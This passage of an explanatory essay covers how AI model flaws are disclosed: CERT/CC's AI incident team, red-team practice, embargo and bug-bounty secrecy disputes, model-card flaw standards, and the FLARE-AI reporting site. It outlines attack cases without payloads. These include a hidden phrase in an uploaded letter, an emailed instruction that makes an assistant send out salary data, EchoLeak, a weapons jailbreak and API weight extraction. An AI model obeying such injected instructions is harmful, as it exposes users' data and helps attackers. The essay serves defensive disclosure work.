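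If the phrase leaked, attackers could use it immediately, because anyone can paste a phrase into a letter, whereas turning a description of a software bug into a working attack often takes skill. Lapwing's developer and CERT/CC should therefore share the phrase only with parties that need it to test a repair. They can warn other application makers without revealing it, advising them not to let a chatbot look up accounts while it is reading uploaded documents. The warning might prompt some attackers to look for the flaw, but a company that follows the advice is protected even if they find it.

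The embargo should also end fairly soon, perhaps once the developer has a repaired model and the makers of the most widely used products have had a few weeks to test it. Waiting for every descendant would prolong the risk to people nobody can find, since they will hear about the flaw only when it becomes public.

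## Do existing disclosure processes suffice for model flaws?

The imaginary researcher who found the flaw in Lapwing knew whom to tell and agreed to keep quiet until the publication date. Many people who find flaws in real models don't know whom to tell and don't agree to wait, and some developers give them nowhere to report. The SEI wants to bring these people into the existing disclosure process for software and adjust it where models differ. Other researchers want a broader system that would also take reports of bias, harmful advice and other flaws that can cause harm without an attacker.

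### Adapting the existing process

In 2023 the SEI formed an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to respond to threats and incidents involving AI and to lead research on them, as Carnegie Mellon University announced. The team began work in August and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It concentrates on systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. The SEI modelled it on an ordinary computer security incident response team, but added machine-learning practitioners to the usual network engineers and administrators. The SEI told people who found vulnerabilities in AI systems to use CERT/CC's usual form, rather than setting up a separate place to report them.

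Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill presented the team's initial lessons at the 2024 RSA Conference, a security industry event. The first was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They also said that existing security processes were mature and should keep evolving to support AI. Problems were harder to diagnose in AI systems because of the systems' complexity, they said, and the tools for finding vulnerabilities in them were not yet good enough. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

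The first lesson depends partly on how "vulnerabilities" is defined. McIlvenny used the word for ordinary software flaws, weaknesses to adversarial inputs, and flaws that allow combined attacks on software and AI. Someone who thinks learned behaviour belongs in another category would reject both the definition and the lesson.

The SEI followed this with a white paper in 2024, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, and a post in 2025, *Protecting AI from the Outside In*. Householder and VanHoudnos, who wrote the 2020 paper with two others, were among the white paper's nine authors. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper about a new reporting system, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite the white paper as evidence that coordinators have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities in their existing workflows.

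Experience with earlier technologies gives the SEI's position some support. CERT/CC's list of common challenges in vulnerability analysis came from a 2014–2015 study of internet-connected devices such as cameras and appliances. Its staff later realised that many of the same problems affected AI. Analysts cannot easily observe what happens inside the system, familiar security tools are poorly suited to it, and developers underestimate how hostile its surroundings will be. McIlvenny makes a similar comparison with industrial control systems and cloud computing in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Security teams had to learn about those technologies too, but did not build a new disclosure system for each.

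The comparison is more useful for analysis than for repair, because a camera, though it may be hard to update, contains code that an engineer can correct. CERT/CC also acknowledges that the main vulnerability databases are heavily biased towards traditional computers, and expects that bias to last for some time.

Others have argued that anyone who wants AI flaws treated separately must justify it. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* cites a submission to NIST by Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, who wanted officials to treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise". Spring has argued the same since moving to CISA. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, write that AI "is a type of software system" and that its makers have the same duties as other software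 manufacturers.

#### Red teams

In 2025 SEI researchers extended the argument from reporting flaws to looking for them. A red team imitates an attacker to test a system's defences. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, including VanHoudnos, 2025) argues that red-teaming AI is a specialised form of red-teaming computer systems, and that the two groups of testers should merge.

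They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, but none reported preparing the engagement, scanning the system or analysing its other vulnerabilities. The cyber teams covered more of these stages, but none attacked an AI component. Some of this difference may come from how the reviewers sorted the papers, since they would probably have put any paper about attacking a model in the AI group.

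The reason for merging is that attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest. EchoLeak, an example added here, combined flaws in the model and in the conventional filters around it. A team that tested only one or the other could have missed how the attack combined them.

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI vulnerabilities are the same in kind as software vulnerabilities, even if the systems are not. They are replying to those who want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI because they see it as different in kind from software. Components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and a designer can build a secure system from insecure parts by adding the right controls.

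Other technologies also have flaws that nobody can patch. Another example besides Spectre is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. It is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace, so the industry blocks particular exploits where it can and adds safeguards that make attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI problem as a class of vulnerabilities and each specific implementation as its own vulnerability, much as the CWE lists types of weakness and the CVE lists individual vulnerabilities.

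Their advice on timing is weaker. They suggest that unpatchable flaws may need longer disclosure timelines, especially in open-source models. When no fix is coming, the main effect of a long embargo is to keep deployers from protecting themselves, unless the parties use the time to develop mitigations.

The argument about attackers also applies only to flaws that attackers can use. Sinha and colleagues count psychological harm among the risks of AI and advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about it. But a chatbot can give dangerous advice to a distressed user without an adversary. A security team may well want to test for this, but that doesn't mean a security coordinator should receive the report.

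### Publish at once or give notice?

The 2020 paper predicted a clash over publication, because machine-learning researchers usually published an attack as soon as they had written it up, while security teams expected anyone who found a flaw to warn the supplier first. In a summary of a talk on the paper, Spring and colleagues wrote that there was no clear line of communication between the researchers who knew about these flaws and the people who ran the affected systems.

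Immediate publication made sense when most attacks were on research models that nobody used, because there was no one to warn. It makes less sense when the target is a product with millions of users, especially if the disclosure includes a working exploit. Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosures to include exploits because defenders can often tell whether ordinary software is vulnerable without attacking it, but this seems less true of models, which suppliers and customers tailor to their own needs. Deployers can use an exploit to test their own versions of a model, but criminals can also use it, which is a good reason to give it to deployers before publishing it.

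Some finders now keep flaws private before publishing them, as is customary in security. Aim Labs kept EchoLeak private for about five months, and the companies named in CERT/CC's note on two shared jailbreaks had at least 17 days' notice. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, the head of the SEI's original CERT said that all the AI vulnerabilities reported to it by then were under embargo. This is weak evidence about researchers in general, because people who dislike embargoes are unlikely to take their findings to CERT/CC.

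Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and that even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. People still post many jailbreaks on social media. Someone who does look for a channel may not find one that works. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, xAI sent only an automated reply. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products, which provided no acknowledgement and no way to describe a method of attack.

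Developers that accept jailbreak reports may demand more secrecy than security teams expected. An ordinary embargo ends after a few months at most, and the finder can then publish. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and findings. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, the finder may not be free to warn that company. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

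In 2020, Spring and colleagues expected security teams to ask impatient researchers to wait. By 2026 some researchers were willing to wait, but the developer either ignored them or wanted them to stay silent indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this pushes jailbreakers towards publishing on X. Their account is partly a complaint from one side of the dispute, but the terms they quote from both programmes leave a finder few other options.

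Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks comes closest to the established custom, and it also lets finders report the same jailbreak to other companies. A few similar programmes would reduce the conflict more than any change to the definition of a vulnerability.

Meanwhile, AI is making security teams less committed to private notice. Jeremy Stanley, who helps to run several software projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from people using language models to search code (Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). He was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find anything a language model had found, and to stop handling such reports in private. That passage is preserved in Jacob's reply (2026) on the same mailing list. If other maintainers stop handling these reports in private, some security teams will adopt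 the machine-learning custom while machine-learning researchers are being asked to give it up.

### Flaws without an attacker

*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) makes the broadest case for new arrangements. It attributes failures in AI reporting to the differences between security reports and other kinds of report, and between cybersecurity and AI security. It calls for an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. It also lists problems that still need work, such as protecting companies' intellectual property and getting the right organisation to take ownership of a vulnerability. CERT/CC would face the same problems, so they are as much a reason for more research as for a new institution.

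Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee make a more detailed proposal in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, also from 2024. They count behaviour as a flaw if it falls outside the intent and scope that the developer states in the model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how well it performs. A finder has to show statistically that the model departs from the card, and an independent panel settles disputes.

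Under the proposal, a model's card sets the standard for judging whether the model has a flaw. Suppose the card for a bank's identity-document classifier states an error rate of at most 1% for photographs from any recent phone. A customer tests 200 photographs from one new phone and gets six errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the expected number of errors would be two, and the chance of six or more would be only about 1.6%, so the customer has good evidence of a flaw. CERT/CC would probably not call it a vulnerability, because no attacker is involved.

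The same example illustrates why the statistics need care. A customer who tested 50 phone models and reported only the worst would have about a 55% chance of getting at least one result this bad, even if the classifier kept its promise for all of them:

1 − (1 − 0.016)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The report therefore has to include the tests that found nothing. Security researchers seldom need to do this, since a single working exploit proves that a buffer overflow exists.

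The main weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the card. If the card is vague, it is hard to prove that a model has a flaw, and a developer can also write the card so narrowly that the behavior doesn't count as one. The publisher of the person detector in the T-shirt example could state that nobody should use it for security. CERT/CC's definition is harder to evade because it includes implicit policies, though analysts then have to argue about what those policies are.

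Participants tried out the process at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference. They received detailed model cards and submitted reports through a dedicated platform, and an independent panel mediated disputes. Longpre and colleagues, including Ghosh, concluded that structured evaluation by outsiders was feasible at scale. The event shows that people can follow the procedure when organisers supply the cards, the platform and the panel. A company might still refuse to let outsiders rule on its commercial product.

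One of the proposal's authors describes it, in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, as the "minimum changes" needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. This alternative to vulnerability disclosure is therefore an adaptation of it, and differs from the SEI's approach mainly in which flaws it accepts. The same author wrote, while preparing for the event, that the paper did not discuss drawbacks mostly because no one had tested the idea.

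*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and others, focuses less on definitions than on the practical obstacles for people outside the companies. It grew out of a 2024 workshop whose participants, according to Carnegie Mellon University, called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI, and better infrastructure for sharing information. The paper also recommends that developers protect researchers who work in good faith. A researcher who probes a model for dangerous answers may break the developer's terms of service, and Bugcrowd quotes the proposal's warning that broad readings of such terms "can deter flaw discovery". Developers would reduce that risk by stating clearly what researchers may test and exempting those who comply from liability.

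The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every company affected by a shared flaw. Bugcrowd calls it "a brilliant idea", and HackerOne, whose staff co-wrote the paper, also promotes its proposals. Both companies sell bug bounty services and would benefit from more disclosure programmes. A coordinator is still needed, because nobody else has a strong incentive to tell one developer about a flaw found in a competitor's model.

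McIlvenny also co-wrote the paper, so the SEI's staff do not all take the same side on whether to use existing institutions or create new ones. In the same year, Sinha and colleagues opposed separate centres for AI. The two positions are compatible if an existing coordinator does the new centre's job, which is roughly what happened next.

### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) in July 2026, an open-source website that turns a finder's answers into a standard report and can send it to several organisations at once. McIlvenny and Greg Strom, an SEI software engineer, co-wrote the FLARE-AI paper.

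The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms ranged from seven fields in OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 in MITRE's AI incident form. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which a coordinator needs to know before deciding what to do. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each.

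The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine people from AI developers and two from CERT/CC. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted detail. As a compromise, the researchers required only six fields and showed others, up to 30 in all, when earlier answers made them relevant. CERT/CC's own form has 13 required fields.

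Suppose a researcher wants to report that an emailed instruction makes an AI personnel assistant send out the salary list. The reporting form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the report stops there, because even submitting the evidence may be illegal, and the site directs the user to specialist authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report.

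| | Someone could misuse the flaw | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The salary leak is a vulnerability if nobody has exploited it. Next, the researcher enters optional contact details and identifies the system. Developers had asked for the model's name and version and how the finder accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on its maker's website than in another company's product.

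The finder then describes the flaw and its impact, and can add steps for reproducing it, supporting files, statistical results and plans for publication. The form asks separately about severity for individuals and for society. Academics had suggested this because a flaw such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users may do little harm to each person but a lot in total. The site also displays the relevant company's rules so that the finder can say which ones the behaviour breaks. The researchers first labelled this field "Policy violations", but changed it to "Potential policy violations" after hearing that the first label sounded as if the finder was admitting wrongdoing, which suggests that finders are nervous about legal trouble.

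In the last step, the researcher can download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose where to send it. The site lists dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases, and suggests recipients from among them based on the researcher's answers. It produces a structured file that other organisations' software can read, and converts it for recipients that use their own formats.

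One possible destination is VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling vulnerability cases, and Strom built the connection to it. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review what arrives and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny says they can then look for the same flaw across suppliers, issue CVE IDs and publish vulnerability notes. A finder who has never heard of CERT/CC can thus start a coordinated case, which addresses the missing line of communication that Spring and colleagues described in 2020.

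#### The evidence so far

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model. Longpre and colleagues give no count of completed reports or comparison with other forms, and they leave the effects on reporting, triage and coordination to future research.

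The paper's sample report suggests that a standard form won't remove the need for skilled analysts. In it, a finder recovered part of some OpenAI models by combining two features of the company's API. The heading names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description says the finder extracted complete matrices from two other models, ada and babbage. The report also says that real-world harm has occurred, though the finder discovered the attack by testing. An analyst at OpenAI or CERT/CC would have to work out which systems were affected and whether anyone had been harmed.

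Easier reporting could also bring more reports than recipients can handle. Researchers warned during the consultation that people would submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested software to detect reports with similar meanings. If a report goes to many places at once, one of them may also reveal it too soon. The design reduces this risk by letting public databases receive less information than developers do, but only if every recipient handles the report as intended.

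FLARE-AI does not yet properly support flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or a supplier's API, so a coordinator would still have to trace most of Lapwing's descendants by other means. Longpre and colleagues list this support as future work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project a first step towards the independent clearing house they want, which would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify every affected developer under a limited embargo, and publish statistics on repair times. They note that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to take part.

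#### Does it settle what counts as a vulnerability?

FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy violated may concern safety or "other undesirable effects" as well as security. The paper then defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them only by who commonly uses each term, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security professionals using "vulnerability".

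A question on the form about bad intentions separates the two. By that test, every jailbreak that could help a criminal is a vulnerability, and nobody has to decide whether a developer's content rules are a security policy. Recipients can disagree with this classification. Google can still treat the report as a content complaint, and a CNA can decline to issue a CVE ID.

This is an improvement for most finders, who no longer need to settle an argument among specialists before reporting a dangerous flaw. If one organisation refuses to act, another still can. Public databases can also list different kinds of flaw together. AVID includes a CVE-numbered prompt injection in Cursor as an "advisory" and a jailbreak that works on several models as a "measurement".

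The dispute over whether model flaws are vulnerabilities matters again when someone has to coordinate a response. For example, a researcher might report a lending model that underrates applicants from one district. The researcher can file this on the form as a hazard, or as a real-world incident if the model has already led lenders to deny people loans. If the report reaches VINCE, CERT/CC will probably consider it out of scope, because there is no attacker and no security impact. An incident database can record the case, and the developer may retrain the model. But if ten lenders use versions of that model and the developer ignores the report, the researcher still needs a coordinator who considers unfair lending within scope.
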